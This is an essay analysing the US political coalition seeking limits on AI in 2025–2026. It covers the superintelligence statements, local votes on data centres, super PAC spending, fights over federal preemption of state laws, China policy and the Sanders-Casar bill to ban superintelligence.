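The most alarmed camp includes people who build AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as the socialist writer Dan La Botz reports in *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (International Viewpoint, 2026). Some 1,300 people at leading AI firms then signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz states the camp's reason bluntly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing that if anyone builds superintelligence, "probably everyone on the planet literally dies".

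Researchers concerned with bias and surveillance care more about systems already in use, such as the algorithm that sorted British visa applications until campaigners forced its withdrawal in 2020. They have allies in Congress on surveillance. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarians on the right, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

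In Gage's summary, the main question for left populists is "who has power?" They believe most people are open to the technology but resent the very rich men who control it. They regard job losses and deepfakes as real grievances and as a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth. Many of them support a moratorium on new data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, partly because slowing construction would give them leverage. Some prefer a "token tax" on AI use, which they hope would bring the companies to the negotiating table.

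Right-wing populists are also angry at technology billionaires. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists antitrust hawks from Trump's movement, labour activists and young voters among those who think AI mainly enriches these billionaires. The group Humans First says it speaks for Trump's base, but people familiar with his administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House.

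Evidence about safety might not answer some religious leaders' objections. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the evangelical minister Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objects to a race without "morally informed parameters", which leaves more room for building such machines eventually.

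Unions want to protect jobs, but they disagree about data centres. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, that they feared for careers they were just starting. Gage adds that actors' and writers' unions want consent and payment when companies train models on their members' work. But the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, and the members of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, have not agreed on a single position.

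Parents' groups want companies held responsible for harm their chatbots cause to children. One of their best-known campaigners, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The child-safety groups disagree about remedies, however. Some want companies to check users' ages, which digital-rights groups condemn as an identity checkpoint for the internet.

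Most opponents of data centres have local complaints about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Mahoney (2026) recounts in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the centres for years before the issue became fashionable. In Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), an organiser from El Paso says rural Texans noticed that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told Newsweek that people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". When someone explained that data centres run GPS and Netflix, participants answered that those already worked fine.

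A concession that satisfied one camp might do nothing for another. The last column below is a guess from each camp's stated complaint.

| Camp | Main complaint | What might satisfy it alone |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear catastrophe | Loss of control, extinction | Convincing evidence that powerful systems are safe |
| Critics of bias and surveillance | Unfair or intrusive systems in use now | Audits and privacy law |
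| Left populists | Too much power in a few companies | Break-ups, taxes or public ownership |
| Right populists | Technology companies that disregard families and workers | Curbs on those companies, but not a larger state |
| Religious groups | Human dignity, family, faith | Useful tools without superintelligence |
| Unions | Jobs, consent, pay | Contracts that protect workers |
| Parents | Harm to children | Rules for children's products only |
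| Opponents of data centres | Bills, water, noise, land | A site in another county, or a company that pays its own costs |

The camps also use the same words to mean different things. According to Gage, people who fear catastrophe use "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while to the ethics researchers it means preventing discrimination, and to Trump's supporters it means protecting children. Investors who oppose regulation see the word as a cover for established companies that want rules written in their favour. Safety researchers use "accountability" to mean testing models, while left populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. A politician who promises both can win approval from people who would write very different laws.

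### Two texts that many camps signed

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy ...". Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security risks and extinction as concerns, so a signatory needed to share only one of them.

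Most heads of AI companies did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition, which lost signatures that a milder statement had attracted. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but asked for no particular action. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* lists both men as missing from the 2025 signatories, along with Elon Musk, who had signed the earlier letter calling for a pause.

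Even so, the text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or who would enforce the ban. The ban's scope isn't fully clear either. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release says "most", a threshold that developers might cross much earlier.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised this kind of objection as soon as the statement came out. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball thought that nobody would enjoy signing a workable version, because it would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to police. He also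 said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was troubled by the condition that safety be proven first, because he couldn't see how current research could go on under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the institute included the condition to win over people like Ball.

Tegmark's comparison is fair in that a public demand can come before a statute. But the campaigners against child labour eventually had to agree on an age, and the signatories here would find that stage harder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described what he signed as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, Russell would have what he asked for, while Moore would presumably still think superintelligence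 immoral and unnecessary. The two men would then want opposite next steps, though that may not happen for a long time. The second condition might also postpone their disagreement, because Moore could keep withholding his "buy-in".

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates from a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Its 33 principles offer something to each camp, repeating the demand to prohibit superintelligence and adding clauses on monopolies, family bonds, privacy, chatbots and legal liability. The organisations behind it include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Humans First, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and several parents' groups. Bannon and Rice signed again, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of surveillance who runs the messaging service Signal, is on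 the same list as the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for two decades. On paper, at least, the camps had come together as Stix and Maas had hoped.

The text is most specific where the signatories have the least to disagree about. It calls for companies to test chatbots before release, as they test drugs, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children. On economics, where a union and a conservative think tank would probably disagree, it says only that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" and that AI monopolies "must be avoided". It mentions no tax, wage rule or break-up. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note saying that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they became policy.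 Those provisions are close to the vague principles Stix and Maas warned about, while the ones on children are close to what they recommended.

### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. By Mills's breakdown, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, instead counts 46 defeats in 47 votes. The median vote for restriction was about 77 per cent. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to put its four decisions on the ballot. Voters overturned all four by about 80 per cent, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

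The one exception is Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. This is weaker evidence of support for the industry than it looks, because the wording didn't mention data centres. In Lundry's count, restrictions won 76 per cent on average where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 per cent where it did not, so some voters in Harwood may have thought they were voting against red tape.

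Only about 260,000 people voted on these measures, mostly in places where the issue had already caused a row, but broader polls show similar opposition. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. The opposition also crosses party lines. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the Newsweek event where Buchanan spoke that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the areas that voted for restrictions.

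Mixed alliances find victories like these the easiest to win, because the goal is to stop something. When a county refuses a data centre, a resident worried about her electricity bill gets what she wanted, but someone who fears superintelligence gains little if the company builds the same centre two counties away.

### What the political committees bought

Several super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, focused mainly on AI in 2026. The post-election edition of Gage's guide, *The AI factions* (2026), puts their spending at $72.3 million by 6 November. Committees that want fewer rules spent $27.9 million of that, and those that want more spent $44.4 million.

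| Committees | Main backers | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | One federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, with $40 million | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
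| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI money "politically toxic" | Everyone they targeted lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats gained more than forty seats in the House and won the Senate in the same election, and party explains almost everything in the table. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans. Gage names nine candidates whom Public First backed in November. All four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of the five Republicans who did. The two populist committees targeted ten people, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The Democratic wave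 can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

Husted's race involved many other factors. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers", but Brown was also a well-known former senator, and White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat him. Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured AI. That figure is informative only when compared with the share among Republicans who kept their seats, and Republicans in Congress tended to favour data centres anyway.

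Candidates on both sides had also changed their message. Mills notes that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had grown more sceptical of data centres before he lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Democrats who advertised against data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that the message hardly set them apart once Republicans had turned against data centres too. It's also possible that the candidates who ran these ads were in more difficult districts.

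A primary is a cleaner test because the candidates belong to the same party. In the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, committees that wanted AI limits spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and an affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39, even though the pro-limits committees had put nearly half of their spending for the cycle into the race. Lasher also had about $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, who gave no AI-related reason. The result shows that spending on this issue doesn't win by itself, but one primary can't settle how much the money matters.

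### Why people say they want limits

Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about AI, and the differences in their questions could explain why. In Buchanan's post-election survey, 1 per cent said AI had driven their vote, and in an NBC poll before the election, 3 per cent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call several factors major, including some she would never have raised herself.

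The most common reason for opposing data centres is probably money. Reason describes higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about them, and Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election" in which data centres were the visible part of the problem. Environmental concern is also growing, according to the AP-NORC poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Persily thinks that wider anxiety about AI, including over executives' own warnings about jobs, affects how people see data centres. If so, people who complain about water may also have a worry that is harder to express. Mamo said the voters he met felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

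In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common answer, given by about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. That is closer to the churches' concerns than to the safety researchers', though some people mentioned losing control of AI.

Support for limits on AI is broad. Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* cites a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI down. The Future of Life Institute's polls need more careful reading. The institute published one with its 2025 statement, in which 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Tegmark presented the second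 figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted only moderate rules as an opponent. For the institute's *New Poll* (2026), pollsters gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, and 69 per cent chose prohibition until superintelligence is proven safe. Such pairs make people weigh an alternative, but the institute commissioned the poll while campaigning for prohibition.

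Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on. People grouped AI companies and data centres with health insurers and drug companies. Some people who want limits on AI may therefore want limits on big companies in general, and they might lose interest in AI if their bills came down.

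## On which questions would the supporters of AI limits divide?

While Congress does nothing about AI, the supporters of limits can avoid settling most of their disagreements. Four decisions would make that harder: how to treat China, whether federal law should override the states' AI laws, whether to accept rules that AI companies also want, and what exactly a ban on superintelligence should forbid. Some supporters have already taken different sides on each.

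### A treaty with China or a quarantine

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risks. He then said that the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips.

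Sanders and Bannon both want limits at home, and both blame "oligarchs" for the danger, but they seem to want opposed next steps towards China. Sanders has compared his treaty to the one that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. That comparison also helps Bannon's case. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles while Washington and its allies kept restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, so a treaty and a chip embargo can coexist. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders's office of the bill he introduced a week after the Assembly, lists export controls among the ways to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence.

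The two positions would conflict over inspections. The 1987 treaty let Soviet inspectors into American missile sites. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants "basic inspections" in an agreement with China, which would presumably put Chinese officials inside American data centres. That is hard to reconcile with a quarantine. The positions would also conflict if Beijing asked for chips in return for accepting limits, as it might well do. Sanders would then have a reason to trade away some of the export controls, while Bannon would have a reason to denounce the treaty and anyone who signed it. Of the possible developments with China, such an offer seems the most likely to make one of them leave.

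Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some people support these export controls because they want America to win the AI race, and others because they want the race to slow down. Suppose the controls keep Chinese developers twelve months behind. Those who want to win would have American companies use the time to get further ahead, while those who want a slower race would have them use it to test what they have already built. The two groups don't have to settle this disagreement while the controls are under threat. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a quarter of the revenue, both groups had grounds to object.

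The US-China talks of autumn 2026 have not forced a choice either. Xi visited Washington in September, and Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for dealing with incidents. In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. An agreement that vague does not require Bannon to accept concessions on chips, and it gives Sanders little of what he asked for in May. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he wanted the two countries' scientists to share technical information and draw up "redlines" for dangerous behaviour, and the governments to make progress towards a treaty.

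The division doesn't follow party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with Xi. That puts him closer to Sanders than to Bannon on this question.

China also matters to the domestic limits, because the standard argument against them is that "China will win". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has said he might accept some guardrails but no moratorium, because "we will lose the race". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the bill with Sanders, heard the same objection from people in the technology industry, who did not want a pause at home without an agreement abroad. If a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, some China hawks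 would probably stop supporting limits on American companies, whereas Sanders would cite the same event as proof that the world needs his treaty. They disagree partly about what China would do. Sanders thinks that Beijing, too, would rather not lose control of its machines. A Chinese scientist on a panel he held with American and Chinese scientists called the idea of a race an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the real danger was letting any other country set the global standard, as Responsible Statecraft reported.

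### Who gets to keep the state laws

States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States, so AI companies and their investors have asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override the state laws or forbid new ones. Supporters of limits have been more united in opposing preemption than in backing any policy of their own.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into his party's budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, also a Republican, had long campaigned for rules to protect children online. She negotiated a five-year version that exempted such rules, but only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 130 organisations warned in a letter that this condition could still doom the states' child-safety laws. Cruz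 would not remove it, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after making it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Cruz voted with the majority because his deal had collapsed, so fewer senators disliked the idea than the vote suggests.

Republican leaders tried again that November, with Trump's encouragement, to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. They gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, crediting the outcome to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

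Trump then signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. No federal statute had overridden a state AI law by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure has still had effects. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. The White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

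The opponents' reasons are compatible, because all of the opponents would be satisfied if Congress left the states alone. But each would accept something different in return for dropping their opposition, and the later proposals are attempts to find out what.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What opponents would get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for five years | Exemptions for children and creators, with a condition | Blackburn withdrew, Senate voted 99 to 1 |
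| Draft by Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Laws on AI development for three years | Audits of the four leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| White House and Blackburn, June 2026 | AI laws for three years | The Kids Online Safety Act, protection against digital replicas, age checks | Deadlocked by late July |
| FRONTIER Act, as of November 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Exemptions for child protection and much else | Sponsor is rewriting it |

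Blackburn's move from the first row to the third was consistent with a condition she had already set, though it looks like a defection. When she left the Cruz deal, she said that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act. A year later the White House offered her that act and two other measures she wanted in exchange for preemption, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. If that package had reached a vote, it would have taken the child-safety partner out of the alliance. It hasn't reached one, partly because the campaigners were less willing than the senator to accept the trade. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) found that the child-safety groups were uncomfortable with giving up state laws, and that factions inside the White House disagreed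 about how many laws to override. Free-speech groups also object to the package, and digital-rights groups dislike age checks on principle. Like Powell's amendment to the school aid bill, the offer pleased one group and alienated another, and it may have repelled about as many people as it attracted.

The 269-page draft by two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the offer to people who fear catastrophe instead. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those audits are close to what people who fear catastrophe have been asking for. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the big technology companies, apparently gave the audits no weight. She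 said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

More surprisingly, the leading safety groups also rejected the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against Trahan in her own state. Leicht, who writes about AI politics and liked the draft, complains in *The Flood* that the advertisements left out its safety provisions and focused on civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, most of whose members would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. LawAI, a legal research group, also viewed the draft more favorably and called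 it a comprehensive safety bill. So people who share the fear of catastrophe have already split over whether to oppose a law that serves their own interests in order to protect their allies' interests.

Leicht concedes that the safety groups may have been right to wait. He doubts the bill would have passed either way, and they were betting that growing public concern would bring a better offer. The offers have improved so far. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force. The Democrats' victory in the midterms probably explains some of this improvement, and Carson's advertisements may explain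 very little of it.

The exemptions in the FRONTIER Act threaten to split the alliance more cleanly than the Blackburn package did. They would keep the states' general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI, so parents, unions and critics of biased algorithms would lose little. The Act would set federal rules in the three remaining areas, which matter most to people who fear catastrophe. Without the floor, groups whose own laws were safe might stop fighting and leave the safety groups to argue alone. The floor would let every group stay in the alliance, but it would give the industry almost none of the uniformity it wanted. Somebody would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast raises and nobody has answered.

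Party loyalty might also divide the alliance, though it hasn't done so yet. In June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to take preemption out of the Obernolte-Trahan plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Republicans were opposing their own president's policy. On the Democratic side, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had called the Cruz-Blackburn compromise a giveaway to technology companies. She later signalled openness to the White House's framework for a national standard, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

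### Rules that AI companies also want

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A few weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to the debate in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expected the bootleggers to get their way, as he thought the biggest banks had after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

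In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for the wave of state laws. The next month he claimed that public distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar network of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation (Fortune, 2025). Sacks was right that a few rich donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, but that can't explain why people object to data centres in places those donors have probably never heard of.

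Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks a week after the first attack. He said Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no interest in harming them. He also said that it would prefer a single national standard, and that the California safety law it had supported put its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The scrubber rule favoured existing power stations over new ones. The California threshold does the reverse, because it burdens the largest AI companies and spares small ones. But some compliance costs are fixed, so the rule could still protect the leaders from their closest competitors, if not from start-ups. If outside audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company that had just crossed the threshold and 0.04 per cent of the revenue of one with revenue of $50 billion.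 Andreessen also has an interest here, since his firm invests in start-ups.

The partners in the alliance disagree about whether it matters if the rules concentrate the industry. Suppose that strict rules left only four companies able to build the most powerful models. People who fear losing control of AI might see this as a small drawback or even a benefit, because inspectors would have only four companies to watch. Left populists, who mainly object to the power of a few companies, would see it as a defeat. Both groups could support the rules and might even agree on their effects, but the first would then want to supervise the four companies, while the second would want to break them up, which would leave more companies to supervise. A law that the companies themselves welcome as sufficient is most likely to divide the two groups.

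Something like it was on offer in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay days before the Pro-Human Assembly, promising to slow work on the most advanced systems and asking for rules on transparency and outside audits. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Sanders called the companies' pledges "a start, but it's not enough", and asked their executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want guardrails. Casar objected that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) led with the same complaint, that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

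Bannon, on the right, is just as suspicious. He accused the chief executives of wanting the public to carry the risks, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits. This suspicion unites the two populist camps and separates them from the groups that take Anthropic's money. After winning his New York primary, Micah Lasher told the two big AI companies that had spent money on the race that he would not be taking his cues from either of them, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's money had gone to his opponent, Alex Bores.

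Leicht expects much more of this money to come, because employees of the leading companies will soon be able to sell their shares and many of them care about safety. A left-wing politician might gladly warn voters about the risks, he writes, but would want nothing to do with groups tied to the companies. He suggests that donors fund many separate organisations, so that each party and faction has one it can trust. That could make the money less conspicuous, but left populists object to its source, which would stay the same.

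### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders announced his ban on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill with Casar on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

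Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It had no number when Sanders and Casar presented it, and neither chamber has since shown any sign of taking it up. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. But Trump has called the existential fears "a hoax". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law must survive his veto. Overriding it would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 67 votes in the Senate.

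The bill has to fill in details that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence left open. It also drops the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, would therefore have to decide whether to support a permanent ban, while Johnnie Moore could support one without difficulty.

The definition is also much wider than the statement's. The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that Astra was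 already illegal under such a definition. Casar says the bill would not stop all AI and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a coalition partner who wants those breakthroughs and fears only a far more powerful system would need narrower wording.

Some supporters of AI limits have already declined to back the bill from Sanders and Casar. Steinhauser said the two deserved credit but that the problem needed "a more measured approach". Other critics of the industry regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of advertising for it, and some groups that campaign against AI companies have not yet supported the bill. Several employees of those companies have endorsed it, although their executives want something milder. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path.

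Sanders supports the ban because machines smarter than people might escape human control and because "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity. Both reasons apply while private companies are building the machines, but only the first applies to a government laboratory, which might lose control of a superintelligent system as easily as OpenAI could but would not be owned by an oligarch. Sanders would probably still want the ban in that case, because the bill's summary forbids any "person or entity" from building such a system and makes no exception for a public laboratory. His allies might disagree. The table lists guesses at their answers, based on the reasons they have given.

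| Camp | Would it still want a ban if a public agency controlled the technology? | If scientists agreed it was safe? |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear catastrophe | Yes, since an agency can lose control too | Mostly no |
| Left populists | Many would not | Yes, while a few companies owned it |
| Right populists | Yes, perhaps more firmly | Yes, if the same companies owned it |
| Religious opponents such as Moore | Yes | Yes |
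| Unions | Depends on jobs and pay | Depends on jobs and pay |

Public control is already being proposed in legislation. In June Sanders introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held shares in those companies, it would lose money whenever a pause hurt them. Voters who relied on its payments might then hesitate to support a pause, even though the pause bill and the fund bill both reflect hostility to concentrated wealth.

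Right populists want to curb the companies without a larger state, but the bill would create a cabinet department with power over a whole industry. Bannon told the Assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated" and take a long time, and he wants Trump to act by executive order. Sanders wants Congress to act. Trump has refused both routes, so for now Bannon and Sanders can agree that he should do something.

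### The case for a common enemy

Despite these divisions, there is a good argument that the alliance will hold. The partners disagree about what they would build, but they all dread a future in which the companies face no limits. In terms of the g and l test, they all gain from curbing the industry, and if that gain is large enough, each can stay even while expecting to lose the later dispute over treaties, departments or ownership. The industry keeps reminding them of this shared interest. Every attempt at preemption since 2025 has brought parents, unions and conservative legislators back together, and the campaign money has made AI harder for politicians to ignore. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with two California congressmen, told The Information after the New York primary that every candidate would now have to answer questions about AI.

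Casar thinks the country is "closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the safety field may get what it wants only with a broader base.

This enemy has divided too. Amodei now asks for rules, and Anthropic has funded some of the campaigns for them, while Andreessen and Brockman have funded a committee that wants fewer. An adversary who offers concessions is harder to unite against, as the preemption fight has begun to show. Leicht thinks the alliance is very good at mobilising against the administration's hands-off policy but can't easily turn to anything else, because its members agree on so little of substance.

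Supporters of AI limits are often advised to keep their alliance narrow. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends that advocates stay out of what it calls hobby politics, such as immigration or the Middle East, and stick to issues that AI policy can't avoid, such as licensing, controls on computing power and treaties with rival powers. This would prevent some pointless arguments between the partners. But the advice doesn't help with disagreements over China, the role of the states, the companies' part in writing the rules or the scope of a ban, because AI policy can't avoid those issues either.

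Sanders and Bannon also disagree about whether Trump is an opponent. Sanders sees him as an obstacle whose ignorance of AI is "truly embarrassing", while Bannon is still trying to persuade him. If Trump signed an order that cut China off from American chips and put a few obligations on American companies, Bannon would have most of what he asked for in September, but Sanders would have neither the treaty nor the department he wants.
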